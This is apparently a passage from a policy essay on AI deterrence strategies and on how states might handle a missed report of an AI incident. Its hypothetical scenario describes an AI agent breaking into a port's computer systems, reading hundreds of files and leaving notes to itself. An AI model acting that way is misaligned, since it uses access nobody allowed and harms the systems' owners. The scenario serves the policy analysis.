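Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a much harsher form of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The attacks could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They argue that the threat would also give states leverage to demand inspections rather than rely on spies alone.

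MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this reasoning is circular. A state has to see a rival cross a red line before it can credibly threaten a response, but it may not be able to see the crossing without the inspections the threat is meant to secure. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. A threat strong enough to deter would then have to extend to targets outside the AI project, which makes escalation more likely.

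Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or they might miss a new training method that needs few chips. If each side expects the other to strike on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first. The spying needed to watch a rival can also cause a crisis.

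Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their plan. They argue that agreed escalation steps, regular talks and verification would make a panicked attack less likely. They propose one fairly specific red line, AI research that runs with no human involvement, but say deterrence can work even when red lines are vague, as it seems to for cyberattacks on the American power grid. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a race also raises the risk of escalation, but considers escalation a real drawback of deterrence. It adds that deterrence works only if the key decision-makers on both sides already believe in it.

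Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to critics who compare their plan with a world free of rivalry. Their answer is weaker when the alternative is an exchange of reports, because the threat of sabotage makes honest reports more dangerous to send. A government that declares the location and size of a data centre helps its rival choose a target. If the government expects an attack once its project looks too advanced, it will want to understate its progress or hide the site.

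Sabotage is also disproportionate to almost any missed report, and no rule on countermeasures permits a missile strike to make a state explain itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose deterring AI-related conflict by making a country's AI systems more resilient. Better defences would also reduce the harm when another state fails to give a warning.

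### An unreported intrusion, from day 1 to day 90

Suppose countries A and B have made a politically binding promise to report any unauthorised access by an AI agent within 72 hours of the first evidence, and to answer queries within 48 hours. They also swap summaries of safety research every three months. Security staff at a port in B then find in their logs that an intruder read 400 files ten days earlier. The intruder connected from a data centre in A, opened hundreds of connections at once and left notes to itself in the port's system, all of which suggest an AI agent. A has reported nothing.

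On day 1, B copies the logs, closes the flaw and blocks the addresses. It warns other ports, then sends A the times and network addresses through the incident channel. It asks whether an agent on A's territory was responsible, whether it is still running, what else it reached and who can stop it. B should not yet accuse A of breaking its promise. The developer may not know about the incident, so the 72 hours may not have started, and a criminal could have rented the computers.

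**Day 7.** If A has confirmed the intrusion and stopped the agent, the two sides can discuss why the report was late. If A has said only that it is "looking into the matter", B should call a meeting, ask for an interim report by a fixed date, and ask A to have the data centre preserve its records, which the operator might otherwise delete.

An evasive reply is weak evidence that a government knew about an incident. Suppose B initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that A's government had known about the intrusion. If a government that knew would be evasive 80 per cent of the time, and one that didn't know would be evasive 40 per cent of the time, the reply should raise B's estimate only to about 46 per cent.

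**By day 30**, A has missed the date for the interim report and stayed away from the meeting. B now has good grounds to announce that A has not answered its query, and to publish enough technical detail for other victims to check their logs. It can propose that three outside experts read the developer's records in A and report only on the intrusion. It can also suspend the research summaries, stating exactly what A must do to get them back. B should keep sending incident warnings and answering A's queries.

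If the duty were part of a treaty, B could also begin the formal procedure for suspending it. Because that procedure allows three months for objections, a suspension would normally take effect around day 120. B could take countermeasures earlier, once it had called on A to comply and offered to negotiate.

If A is still refusing to explain on day 90, B can end joint research projects and ask other governments to compare their experiences of dealing with A. If the experts or B's own evidence have identified the developer, B can also exclude it from government contracts until it reports directly. B could also give four months' notice and leave the agreement around day 210, but it would gain little by leaving because it would lose its right to an answer the next time its staff find an intruder.

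Normal exchange should resume when A sends the missing facts, confirms that the agent has stopped and hands over the traces other victims need to recognise it. A should also correct whatever caused the silence, for instance by requiring the developer to report to a named office. B would then restart the summaries within a week and lift the exclusion once it had checked the developer's report. B should not insist on an apology or an admission of fault, because A's lawyers might delay the report for months to avoid giving one. If the records showed that A's government had known since the first week, B could reasonably ask for more, such as monthly access to the developer's incident log for a year.
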